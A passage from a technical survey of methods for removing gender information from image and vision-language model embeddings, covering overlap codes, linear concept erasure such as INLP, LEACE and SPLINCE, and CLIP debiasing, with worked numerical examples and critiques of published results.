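The earlier version includes a similar test with CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, but its results contradict each other. A linear classifier had 91.8% accuracy and a parity gap of 83.7 points, while CAD-VAE had 92.1% accuracy and a parity gap of 13.3 points. Men make up about two-fifths of CelebA, so even if all the linear classifier's errors were on men, its error rates for women and men would add up to only about 21 points. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the base-rate gap must then be at least 63 points (83.7 − 21). With that gap, CAD-VAE's error rates would have to add up to at least about 50 points, which is impossible at 92.1% accuracy. At least one of the two results must be wrong, so the CLIP test needs independent replication.

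### Whether to use the overlap

Example images from the decoders in both papers suggest what the overlap code holds. Replacing a face's protected and overlap codes with another person's added makeup or a moustache, but replacing the protected code alone did not. A smile detector loses little by ignoring makeup and moustaches, but in other tasks the overlap code may hold much of the evidence for the label.

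In the running example, the label is "attractive" and makeup is the only shared feature. Suppose that, leaving makeup aside, 250 of the 1,000 women are clearly positive, 250 are clearly negative, and 500 are borderline, and that the numbers are the same for men. Annotators give a borderline face the positive label only if it has makeup, which 90% of women and 10% of men wear. Then 250 + 450 = 700 women and 250 + 50 = 300 men get the positive label.

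This is the kind of split that FADES aims for. The task code records whether a face is clearly positive, clearly negative or borderline, and it is independent of gender. The overlap code records makeup. Among people who wear makeup, 75% of both women and men have the positive label, and among those who do not, 25% do. A classifier that uses only the task code has to guess on the borderline faces. Suppose it marks them all as positive:

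| | Task code alone | Task and overlap codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Parity gap | 0 | 40 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 24 points | 0 |

Without the overlap code, the classifier wrongly marks 50 of the 300 negative women and 450 of the 700 negative men as positive. Including the code corrects all these errors and restores the full base-rate gap. Park and colleagues' cleaning step would not offer a compromise here, because makeup is a single yes-or-no feature in this example, and any version of it that is independent of gender can't depend on whether the person wears makeup.

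A hospital's classifier for nurses could produce the same numbers, with a uniform in place of makeup. The hospital would have a good reason to include the overlap code, whereas for "attractive" the code would reproduce the annotators' taste for makeup. People have to decide whether to include the overlap code, because the codes and the three measures are identical in both cases.

In practice, an overlap code can also mix features that should be treated differently. CAD-VAE's code consists of 32 unnamed numbers. For a hair-color classifier, these might record both baldness, which is relevant, and ties, which are not. Using the whole code would let the classifier rely on ties, but discarding it would remove the information about baldness. Keeping only baldness would require separating the two within the code, and training with only a target label and a protected attribute does not encourage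 that separation.

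## Removing a linear subspace from an image embedding

An overlap code requires training a new encoder. Subspace projection takes much less computation because it keeps the existing encoder and edits the embeddings it produces. The method treats an embedding of 512 numbers as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A designer finds the directions in that space along which women and men differ, sets each embedding's components along those directions to zero, and usually trains a new final layer on the edited embeddings.

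### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product z · u measures how far an embedding z extends along that direction, and (z · u)u is the projection of z onto it. Subtracting the projection leaves

z′ = z − (z · u) u

If u is (1, 0), the embeddings (3, 2) and (−5, 2) both become (0, 2). The vectors that the projection sends to zero form its kernel, here the horizontal axis. Its possible results form its range, here the vertical axis. A projection is orthogonal if its kernel and range are at right angles, and oblique otherwise.

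The main decision is which direction to remove. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, with average embeddings of (0.5, 0.5) for women and (−0.5, −0.5) for men. The averages differ by (1, 1), a distance of 1.41. Over the whole dataset, the two entries are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute and removes the direction of its weights. In the example, a least-squares classifier relies mostly on the first entry, which is less noisy, and its weights are proportional to (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the direction (1, −4), along which the group averages are still 0.73 apart. A new classifier could use this difference, so INLP trains another one, removes its direction too, and continues until the classifiers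 fail. With each round's weights w scaled to length 1, the final projection is a product of matrices:

P = P_m × … × P₂ × P₁, where P_i = I − w_i w_iᵀ

Each round removes one more dimension when the attribute has two values. *Shielded Representations* (2023) warns that repeated projections also shrink the embeddings, eventually to zero.

Mean projection removes the difference between the group averages directly:

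u = (m_women − m_men) / ‖m_women − m_men‖

In the example this is the direction (1, 1), and one step makes the averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this step, called mean projection, with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. Mean projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed the rest of the space less, as measured by each word's nearest neighbors and its similarity to other words. But INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

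### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

An embedding linearly guards gender if no linear score predicts gender with a lower average loss than the best constant score. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is true for every convex loss exactly when the groups have equal average embeddings. If a share p of the people are women, the covariance between an embedding and gender is

Cov(z, A) = p (1 − p) (m_women − m_men)

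so the averages are equal exactly when the covariance is zero. The step from there to linear guardedness is short:

1. Take any linear score w · z + b and any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Convexity means that the average loss over several scores is at least the loss at their average.
2. Replacing every woman's score with the women's average score therefore cannot increase the women's loss, and the same applies to the men.
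3. Because the score is linear, a group's average score equals the score of its average embedding. Both groups have the same average embedding, so both have the same average score.
4. Everyone now has the same score, and the loss is no higher than before. A constant is therefore at least as good as any linear score.

The proof applies to a classifier's loss but not to its accuracy. In the earlier example, the entry was 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. This entry has zero covariance with gender, so it meets the definition of linear guardedness. But the linear rule "a man if the entry is above 0.5" is correct for all the women and half of the men, or 75% of people. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because a constant score has a lower loss. The same rule could appear in a task classifier, which would then give one label to half of the men and none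 of the women. Linear guardedness makes the groups' average scores equal, but it doesn't guarantee demographic parity in the decisions.

### LEACE

Many projections make the averages equal, because the condition determines only what the kernel must contain. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance that they move. Its formula is

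r(z) = z − W⁻¹ Q W (z − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two entries are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the protected direction in the whitened space. LEACE thus whitens an embedding, finds its protected part, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. (If some directions have no variance at all, a pseudoinverse replaces W⁻¹.)

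For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies. Writing c for the covariance between embedding and gender, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the embeddings,

r(z) = z − c × [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ] / [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c ]

The first bracket is a linear regression's prediction of gender minus the average prediction. So LEACE moves each embedding parallel to the line between the two group averages, by an amount proportional to this difference.

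In the example, mean projection subtracts (0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂) from both entries, and LEACE subtracts (0.8z₁ + 0.2z₂). Both make the averages equal, but the average squared change is 2.5 for mean projection and 1.6 for LEACE. Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projections because these projections move a point to the nearest place in a given range. LEACE improves on this by also choosing the range, and the best projection is usually oblique.

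### Preserving covariance with the task

LEACE doesn't use the target label, so it can remove task information along with gender. For example, two whitened features might covary with gender along the direction (1, 0) and with the target label along (0.6, 0.8). On whitened features, LEACE is an orthogonal projection, which here sets the first entry to zero. The task direction becomes (0, 0.8), whose squared length is 0.64, so 64% of the squared task covariance remains.

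Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a projection that avoids this reduction. They called it SPLICE in the preprint and SPLINCE in the published version. It must satisfy two constraints:

P × Cov(z, A) = 0

P × Cov(z, Y) = Cov(z, Y)

Among the projections that do, SPLINCE is the one that changes the embeddings least. In the example, its matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1). Multiplying by each direction confirms both constraints:

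(1, 0) → (0 × 1 + 0.75 × 0, 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (0, 0)

(0.6, 0.8) → (0 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8, 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)

SPLINCE deletes the protected direction and leaves the task direction unchanged. This requires a larger edit than LEACE makes, with an average squared change of 1.56 compared with 1.

SPLINCE loses the same 36% as LEACE. LEACE maps both (2, 1) and (−2, 1) to (0, 1), and SPLINCE maps both to (0.75, 1). SPLINCE sets the first entry to 0.75 times the second, so its output contains no information beyond the second entry. With either projection, a linear regression on the features explains 64% as much of the variation in the label as it did before projection.

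Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose two projections, P₁ and P₂, have the same kernel. The difference between an embedding z and P₂z is in the kernel of P₂, so P₁ also sends that difference to zero. Therefore

P₁ z = P₁ (P₂ z)

If two linear projections have the same kernel, the output of each is a linear function of the output of the other. Every linear classifier on one set of outputs therefore has a counterpart on the other set that gives every image the same score, so the amount of linear task information that survives depends only on the kernel. If the training loss also has a unique minimum and no penalty on the weights, refitting the final layer produces the same predictions after either projection. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same kernel for a two-valued attribute, so they are interchangeable under these conditions.

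SPLINCE has no solution when the protected and task directions coincide, because no projection can both delete a vector and preserve it. It also becomes unstable as the two directions get closer. With a task direction of (0.96, 0.28), LEACE keeps only 8% of the squared task covariance, while SPLINCE keeps all of it. But the 0.75 in SPLINCE's matrix becomes 0.96/0.28, or about 3.4, so noise in the second entry reappears in the first at 3.4 times the size.

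### When the choice of range matters

The equivalence no longer holds if training penalizes large weights, as it often does to prevent overfitting. In the two-feature example, suppose the best classifier gives the second original feature a total weight of 1. After LEACE, its weights must be (0, 1), with a squared size of 1. After SPLINCE, it can use (0.48, 0.64), which gives the same scores because 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.64 = 1, but has a squared size of 0.64. The same penalty therefore suppresses the task signal less after SPLINCE than after LEACE.

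The projection's range also matters if nobody refits the classifier. Suppose the original weights are (0.6, 0.8) and a score above 1 means a positive label. An image whose second entry is 1 scores 0.8 after LEACE and 1.25 after SPLINCE, so the two projections lead to opposite predictions. Keeping the original weights is common with large language models, where retraining the last layer often takes too much compute.

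Holstege and colleagues tested refitting with a penalty on a language model that identified professors from short biographies. They removed gender and varied how strongly it correlated with being a professor in the training data, then tested on data without that correlation. When 90% of the training examples were male professors or female non-professors, LEACE kept about 7% of the squared task covariance, and SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection here, kept 0.1%. SPLINCE did better than both when the correlation was strong, but the differences disappeared as the penalty shrank, as the theorem predicts. With frozen language models, SPLINCE reduced gender stereotypes and preserved related factual information.

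Their demonstration on images was much simpler. They took 50-by-50-pixel greyscale CelebA pictures, applied the projections directly to the 2,500 pixel values without an encoder, and tried to remove smiling while preserving glasses. The edited pictures show which parts of a face each projection alters. But the researchers judged them only by eye, and smiling is not a protected attribute, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the fairness of an image classifier.

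### Correlated labels and leakage within each label

The kernel can be a poor choice when base rates differ. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish linear guardedness over the whole population from linear guardedness among people with the same target label. They prove that if the label and the protected attribute are associated, an embedding with both properties cannot contain a linear task signal.

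The running example shows why. Suppose women and men with the same label have the same average embedding, m₊ for positive people and m₋ for negative people. Since 70% of women and 30% of men are positive, the overall averages are

women: 0.7 m₊ + 0.3 m₋

men: 0.3 m₊ + 0.7 m₋

These differ by 0.4 (m₊ − m₋). Making them equal too would require m₊ = m₋, and then no linear classifier trained in the usual way could predict the label.

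LEACE and SPLINCE give women and men the same average embedding overall. Because women have a higher base rate, the averages must then differ between women and men within the labels if any linear task signal survives. If this difference (women minus men) is the same for both labels, it equals −0.4 times the difference between the average embeddings of positive and negative people. Any linear classifier that predicts the label then gives women lower average scores than men with the same label. This is the linear form of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. As with full independence, the projection compensates for the base rates only while they stay the same.

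He and colleagues tested four vision models on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. After LEACE, the protected attribute was still detectable among images with the same target label in all four models. The gap between the results of a probe that ignored the target label and one that accounted for it grew as the two attributes became more strongly associated. A near-chance result from a probe that ignores the target label is therefore weak evidence that the protected attribute is undetectable among images with the same label.

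Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the group averages separately within each label. The embedding can still contain whatever information the label gives about gender. On CelebA, TC-LEACE preserved more task information than LEACE mainly for pairs of strongly associated attributes. In the running example, someone who knew only the labels could predict gender with an AUC of 70%, so a probe should be able to do at least that well on any embedding that predicts the label perfectly. TC-LEACE suits a designer who accepts the difference in base rates and wants similar treatment within each label, but not one who wants demographic parity.

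### A bias direction from class averages

Thong and Snoek (2021), in *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*, also compare groups within each class, but they look for one direction that many classes share. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, average the embeddings of each group separately. For "smiling", this gives one average for women and one for men.
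2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives one difference vector per class.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these vectors to find the direction b that explains most of their variation.
4. Remove b from every embedding with the orthogonal projection z − (z · b)b, where b has length 1.

They first examined a network trained on small photographs from Wang, Qinami and colleagues, who had made most of the images color in some classes and greyscale in others. One direction explained far more of the variation than any other, whereas random vectors showed no such pattern. So the network encoded the difference between color and greyscale in a similar way across classes.

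For CelebA, Thong and Snoek combined the projection with domain-independent training, in which women and men have separate final layers. They also changed those layers to represent each label by a learned vector and compare it with the image by angle. The results are averages over 34 attributes, with gender protected:

| Method | Weighted precision | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
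| Plain training | 74.7% | 23.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Domain-independent training | 75.4% | 17.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Thong and Snoek, without projection | 76.3% | 12.0 points | 6.1 points |
| Thong and Snoek, with projection | 75.3% | 6.7 points | 4.1 points |

The projection reduced the parity gap by 5.3 points and the equalized odds gap by 2.0 points, and lowered precision by 1.0 point. That is a good tradeoff for removing a single direction. But the separate layers and the new label representation had already produced most of the improvement over plain training, and the experiment doesn't show how well the projection would work on an ordinary classifier.

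The procedure also needs many classes. In a separate test with one yes-or-no target, Thong and Snoek left out the projection because principal component analysis of only two difference vectors would not be meaningful. The "attractive" task in the running example is also yes-or-no, so a designer would have to use mean projection, LEACE or TC-LEACE.

### Adding shared directions back

A designer can also remove every direction related to gender and then restore some of them. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, call their version Sequential Fair Projection (SFP). It starts from two sets of directions, one containing everything the features reveal about the target label and the other everything they reveal about the protected attribute. Directions in both sets are shared. The method then works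 as follows:

1. Keep the task directions that are orthogonal to all the protected directions, and train a classifier on them.
2. Add the shared direction that is most informative about both label and attribute, and train again.
3. Continue until all the shared directions are back.
4. Among the classifiers that keep at least 95% of the original validation accuracy, choose the one with the smallest fairness gap.

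Shi and colleagues prove that restoring shared directions to the embedding never raises the best possible prediction error. In their simulations, the error fell as directions were restored, but the gap in error between groups grew. The number of shared directions thus works like the fairness weight λ in other methods, except that it must be a whole number and each step adds an identifiable direction. Someone could inspect a direction before restoring it, but the method ranks directions by how predictive they are and doesn't assess whether using them is legitimate.

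They also state that the predictions are independent of the protected attribute when no shared directions have been put back. This claim needs an extra condition, because orthogonal directions can still be dependent, as with Sarhan and colleagues' orthogonal codes. Whitening removes correlation between them, but other kinds of dependence can remain unless the features follow a normal distribution.

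The definition of "shared" is also narrow. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but neither set contains the other's direction, so the sets share nothing under this definition. Removing (1, 0) still eliminates 36% of the squared task covariance, and there is no shared direction to restore.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets, not on images. They used Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and Bank, which records whether customers accepted a deposit offer, with age as the protected attribute. The parity gap here is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

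| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on all features | 84.9% | 17.4 points | 91.2% | 6.7 points |
| INLP | 68.3% | 4.2 points | 70.1% | 0.9 points |
| SFP | 76.9% | 3.8 points | 89.7% | 0.5 points |

SFP was more accurate than INLP on both datasets and had slightly smaller parity gaps. The comparison disadvantages INLP, which ran for 100 rounds and may have removed far more than necessary. Given Adult's base rates, predicting a low income for everyone would be correct at least 69% of the time, which is better than INLP's result. Because about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, the accuracy of that constant guess would be roughly 75%, only two points below SFP's. SFP also kept only 91% of the original accuracy, less than the 95% that the selection rule requires on validation data.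 The Bank result is more encouraging, since accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

### Non-linear recovery

After a linear projection removes an attribute from an embedding, a non-linear probe can still recover some information about it. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested this in *MANCE* on CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, erasing each of the 40 attributes in turn. After either LEACE or INLP, a newly trained two-layer network still predicted the erased attribute 4 to 7 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common value. On text embeddings, the gap after LEACE was about 19 points. The face experiments used only 1,200 training images per attribute, so a probe trained on more data might recover more.

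Some methods extend projection to non-linear probes. *Shielded Representations* trains a neural network to predict the attribute, with a score f(z) that is zero when the network is undecided, and then moves each embedding towards that point:

z′ = z − f(z) × ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²

The gradient ∇f(z) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, and the formula becomes INLP's projection, but a neural network's gradient varies between embeddings, so each one moves in its own direction. In Avitan and colleagues' tests, this method also left 4 to 7 points of leakage on the face embeddings.

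MANCE limits the direction of each move instead. It finds the unedited embeddings closest to the one it is editing and moves only along the directions in which they vary. This is meant to keep the edit among realistic embeddings, which should do less damage to other attributes. The strongest version starts with LEACE, then equalizes part of the groups' spread. It brought the probe's performance close to that of the constant guess on the attributes it could erase without much damage.

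Erasing an attribute while preserving others was harder when they were strongly correlated. Avitan and colleagues allowed an average loss of 1 point of accuracy on five preserved attributes. The strongest version of the method met this limit for 39 of 40 attributes when the preserved ones were the least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. For "Male", the most correlated attributes included lipstick, heavy makeup and "attractive". The method's success also depends on the probe used to measure it, so it lacks the kind of proof that LEACE has for linear probes.

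### Errors from a limited sample

Even the linear guarantee is exact only for the images the designer used to estimate the direction. He et al. point out that a linear probe trained on those same images after LEACE must perform at chance, so its failure is no evidence that the erasure works on new images.

The error can be large because an embedding has many entries. Suppose an embedding has 512 uncorrelated entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages for women and men are 1 unit apart. With 1,000 images of each group, the chance errors in the two estimated averages combine into a vector with a length of about √(512 × 2/1,000), or 1 unit. The estimated direction is then off by about 45 degrees, and removing it leaves the group averages about 0.7 units apart on new images. With 80,000 images of each group, roughly the size of CelebA's training set, the remaining gap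 is about 0.1 units. A designer with a small dataset therefore needs separate images to check whether a projection has worked.

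## Subspace projection in models that link images and text

After projecting gender out of an embedding, a designer usually trains a new final layer. CLIP and other vision-language models often have no such layer to retrain, because they classify an image by comparing it with captions. A method that removes gender from their embeddings therefore has to preserve the match between images and text.

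### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose embeddings have the same number of entries. To compare an image with a caption, CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1 and takes their dot product, which is called the cosine similarity. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, describe how training works. Each step uses a batch of images with their own captions. For a caption t and its image v, it computes

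s(t, v) = exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ)

The sum runs over every image v′ in the batch, and τ is a number learned in training. Suppose a caption's similarity is 0.3 with its own image and 0.2 with the only other image. With τ = 0.1, s is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. Training raises this share, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart. Training also does the same for each image across all the captions.

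To search for "a photo of a doctor", CLIP encodes the phrase, computes its similarity with every image, and returns the most similar images first. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and picks the closest one. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the classes.

Web captions contain stereotypes, and CLIP learns them. In its text embeddings, "doctor" is unusually similar to "male" and "nurse" to "female", as Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for medical content and one for gender, and the gender entry is positive for men. The phrase "a photo of a doctor" has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Two equally clear pictures of doctors have the embeddings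 (0.8, 0.6) for a man and (0.8, −0.6) for a woman. The phrase's similarity is 0.94 with the man's picture and 0.60 with the woman's, so an image search for the phrase ranks the man first. Setting the phrase's gender entry to zero and rescaling the embedding to length 1 gives (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8 with both pictures.

### Estimating the gender direction

The easiest way to find a gender direction is to subtract the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" from that of "a photo of a male doctor". A designer can also subtract the average embedding of photographs of women from that of photographs of men, but the result includes everything else that differs between the groups. If 70% of the men and 20% of the women wear ties, the gender direction includes half of the tie direction. Using pairs of images that differ only in gender avoids this, because any tie appears in both images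 and cancels out.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) introduced an early projection method that uses prompts to edit only the text embeddings and needs no additional training or data. Lian and colleagues object that it projects out the embeddings of the gendered prompts themselves, not just the difference between them. For example, if the two embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), they span the whole plane, so projecting them out also deletes "doctor". Their difference, (0, 1.2), spans only the gender axis.

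Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases. In association tests, the image encoder linked careers with men, while the text encoder's significant biases concerned race and gender in science. Earlier methods edited only one encoder's embeddings or deleted the same entries from both. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods damage the match between images and captions, a problem they call over-debiasing.

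Their own method adds a small trained module to a frozen CLIP. The module extracts a bias component from each image and caption, which the method then subtracts. One training loss compares these components with a large set of recent embeddings and makes the pattern of similarities agree across images and text. Another makes the edited versions of "a photo of a male person" and "a photo of a female person" match the same images, while keeping the matches close to CLIP's original ones.

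Editing both sides matters less for a full orthogonal projection. If P removes the gender direction, then

(Pt) · v = (Pt) · (Pv)

so once the caption has no gender component, removing the image's component changes only the image's length. Editing both can still help if the encoders store gender in different directions, or if the method removes only part of it.

### Subspace Projection Debiasing

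In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gender occupies particular entries of an embedding, as a method called SFID assumes. SFID trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender and selects the 100 entries that matter most for this prediction. It then replaces each of these entries with its average over images that the forest classifies with low confidence.

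In 512-entry CLIP embeddings of FairFace images, the 100 entries selected for gender included 37 of the 100 selected for race and 31 of the 100 selected for age. Zhao and colleagues call this severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 would share about 20 entries, and the race and age sets shared about that many. The selection was also unstable, since only 40 of the 100 gender entries were selected again on FACET.

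The probe results are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues' own method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), uses INLP to find and remove whole directions. The table shows how accurately new linear probes predicted each attribute:

| Removed | Gender | Race | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 100 entries selected for gender (SFID) | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| 1 gender direction | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
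| 5 gender directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 gender directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 5 race directions | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 race directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 age directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Replacing a fifth of the entries barely affected the gender probe, but removing five directions had a large effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP spreads each attribute over several directions. This is expected for race, because the averages of seven groups can differ in up to six independent directions. Gender has only two groups here, so mean projection would need to remove only one direction. The number of directions SPD needs to remove therefore depends partly on how INLP chooses them.

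SPD then puts a neutral value back. If U is the matrix whose rows are the removed directions and z̄ is the average embedding of the low-confidence images, the edited embedding is

z″ = z − UᵀUz + UᵀUz̄

If the low-confidence images average 0.3 along a removed direction, every embedding gets 0.3 there instead of 0. Because the value is the same for every image, it can't distinguish women from men, but it keeps the embeddings closer to their usual position. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this change raised occupation classification accuracy from 50.2% to 51.4% and left the gap between groups almost unchanged. The accuracy gain was smaller on two other models.

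The two downstream tests used five directions. One test classified FACET photographs into 52 occupations, and the other searched 1,000 Flickr30K photographs using captions rewritten to be gender-neutral. Skew compares a group's share of the top 100 results with its share of all the images, on a logarithmic scale. A skew of 0.07 means the group's share of the top results is about 7% higher or lower than its share of all the images.

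| Model and method | Occupation accuracy | Occupation gap | Correct image ranked first | Skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 52.2% | 11.6 points | 58.9% | 0.172 |
| with SFID | 52.1% | 10.2 points | 58.5% | 0.074 |
| with SPD | 51.3% | 9.9 points | 59.7% | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 55.7% | 11.7 points | 80.8% | 0.236 |
| with SFID | 53.7% | 9.9 points | 78.0% | 0.203 |
| with SPD | 54.3% | 9.9 points | 79.1% | 0.186 |

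The method transferred from labeled faces to occupations and everyday scenes, but lowered classification accuracy by about one point. Its effect on retrieval ranged from a small gain to a loss of 1.7 points. SPD was only slightly fairer than SFID, by margins within the reported variation. A linear probe could still recover gender almost fully after SFID, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to fairness on these tasks.

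The formula given for the occupation gap also can't have produced the published figures. It averages the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts each of the 52 occupations. Each group's prediction rates add up to 100%, so that average can't exceed 2/52, or 3.8 percentage points. The published figures are more likely differences in accuracy within each occupation.

Zhao and colleagues also used SPD with image generators. For prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a banker", the more common gender in each occupation made up an average of 83.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's images, and SPD lowered this to 78.7%. Choosing each person's gender by coin toss would give about 62% rather than 50%, because there were only ten images per occupation.

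### What else the removed directions contain

Projection assumes that an attribute's subspace can be separated from occupation, clothing and setting. The probes support this for gender, since removing ten gender directions left race and age intact. But removing ten age directions hid gender more thoroughly than removing ten gender directions did. The later directions that INLP finds for an attribute evidently contain a lot of other information.

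*Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) shows that projection can strengthen other associations even when the subspaces are perfectly separate. An embedding of length 1 with a gender component of 0.6 has length 0.8 after projection. Cosine similarity divides by the length, so every difference in similarity that doesn't involve gender grows by 25%. If the embedding's similarity to "indoors" was 0.10 higher than its similarity to "outdoors", it is now 0.125 higher.

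This rescaling does not reorder search results if the designer edits only the phrase, because every image's score grows by the same factor. It can reorder them if the designer edits the images. The vector for a picture that clearly shows someone's gender loses more length than the vector for a picture of someone from behind, so its other similarities grow more.

When the subspaces overlap, projection can strengthen or weaken the other association. Gerych and colleagues measured the overlap as the highest average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts. It was 0.03 for gender and race on FairFace and CelebA, but 0.23 for gender, season and color in a set of fashion product photographs. The 0.23 might come from season and color alone, but it suggests that separability is a less safe assumption for clothing.

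WRING, an alternative to projection, replaces the removed component with one of the same length that is equally similar to both groups. The embedding keeps its length, so associations with orthogonal concepts don't change. In an experiment with synthetic vectors, projection strengthened the association with an orthogonal concept and WRING left it unchanged.

These results do not establish that gender is separable from occupation. On FACET, SPD removed only about 1.7 points of CLIP's 11.6-point gap. The rest could come from gender information that remains after five directions are removed, from differences in clothing and setting between women and men in the same job, or from photographs of one group being harder to classify.

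### A closed-form compromise

If the gender directions also carry useful content, a designer may want to remove only part of them. Lian and colleagues derive a formula for how much to remove. They use a language model to write gendered versions of a prompt, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor", and average the embeddings for each gender. The difference between the averages gives the gender direction, so the method needs no images or gender labels.

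An embedding of length 1 then splits into an attribute component of length a and a neutral component of length n, where a² + n² = 1. The edited embedding keeps both directions but has an attribute component of length α, which Lian and colleagues call leakage. They measure the loss of meaning by how far the edited embedding's similarity with the original falls below 1:

loss = 1 − αa − n√(1 − α²)

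With α = a, nothing changes and the loss is zero. With α = 0, the leakage is zero and the loss reaches its maximum, 1 − n. This is full orthogonal projection, one extreme of the trade-off. The formula chooses a point in between, where leakage and loss are the same fraction of their maximum values:

α / a = loss / (1 − n)

For the phrase (0.96, 0.28), the solution is α = 0.108 with a loss of 0.015, each 39% of its maximum. This fraction hardly depends on the embedding. It is 38% when the attribute component is tiny and 40% when a = 0.6, so the method keeps about two-fifths of the gender component in most inputs.

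That is why editing both images and text matters here. In the doctor example, the man's picture leads the woman's by 0.34. Editing only the phrase reduces the lead to 0.13, and editing the pictures too reduces it to 0.05, so the man still comes first. On Flickr30K, Lian and colleagues reduced skew from 0.203 to 0.133 by editing only the text, and to 0.118 by editing both.

The utility guarantee limits how much the similarity between an image and a caption can change:

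change ≤ √(2 × image loss) + √(2 × text loss)

For the phrase and either picture in the example, the limit is 0.57, compared with 0.92 for full projection. A change of 0.57 could still completely reorder search results. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is geometric and does not directly cover measures such as F1 or recall.

The experiments used a larger version of CLIP (ViT-L/14). For blond hair, the gap is the average difference in true positive rates between four groups defined by gender and age, using the label with the larger difference. For searches, recall is how often the correct image appears in the top five results, and skew is measured over the top 1,000.

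| Method | Blond hair, F1 | Blond hair, gap | COCO, recall | COCO, skew | Flickr30K, recall | Flickr30K, skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged CLIP | 54.0% | 45.0 points | 83.8% | 0.134 | 91.0% | 0.203 |
| Projection from biased prompts | 49.3% | 42.1 points | 74.5% | 0.136 | 84.4% | 0.141 |
| SFID | 52.8% | 41.6 points | 77.4% | 0.132 | 86.8% | 0.136 |
| Closed form | 56.5% | 40.1 points | 81.1% | 0.101 | 90.4% | 0.118 |

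The closed-form method preserved recall much better and reduced skew more than the other methods. It still lost 2.7 points of recall on COCO, and the gap for blond hair remained very large. On FACET, the gap for the worst occupation fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 points, with almost no change in F1.

The same edit also reduced gender imbalance in images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. For neutral prompts about 34 occupations, the average share of the more common gender fell from 84% to 78%. When the prompt specified a gender, human annotators found that 74.6% of the images matched it, compared with 75.4% before the edit. Projection from biased prompts lowered this to 53.4%. Although the closed form largely preserved the stated gender, it lowered an automatic score of how well the images matched their prompts from 32.8 to 24.2.

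### Removing gender only when it is neither stated nor shown

The closed form reduces gender information in "a photo of a female doctor" as well as in "a photo of a doctor", although the first phrase specifies gender. Difference-aware fairness holds that a model should treat groups differently when the context warrants it and alike otherwise. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues proposed the idea for language models in 2025, with legal exemptions that apply to one gender as an example. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image captions. A caption should call someone "a person" if the photograph doesn't show their gender, and keep "woman" if it does.

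BioPro edits the internal embeddings of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that are similar except for the person's gender, and subtract one from the other in each pair.
2. Find the two directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Measure how far a new image's embedding extends along the first direction, in either sense.
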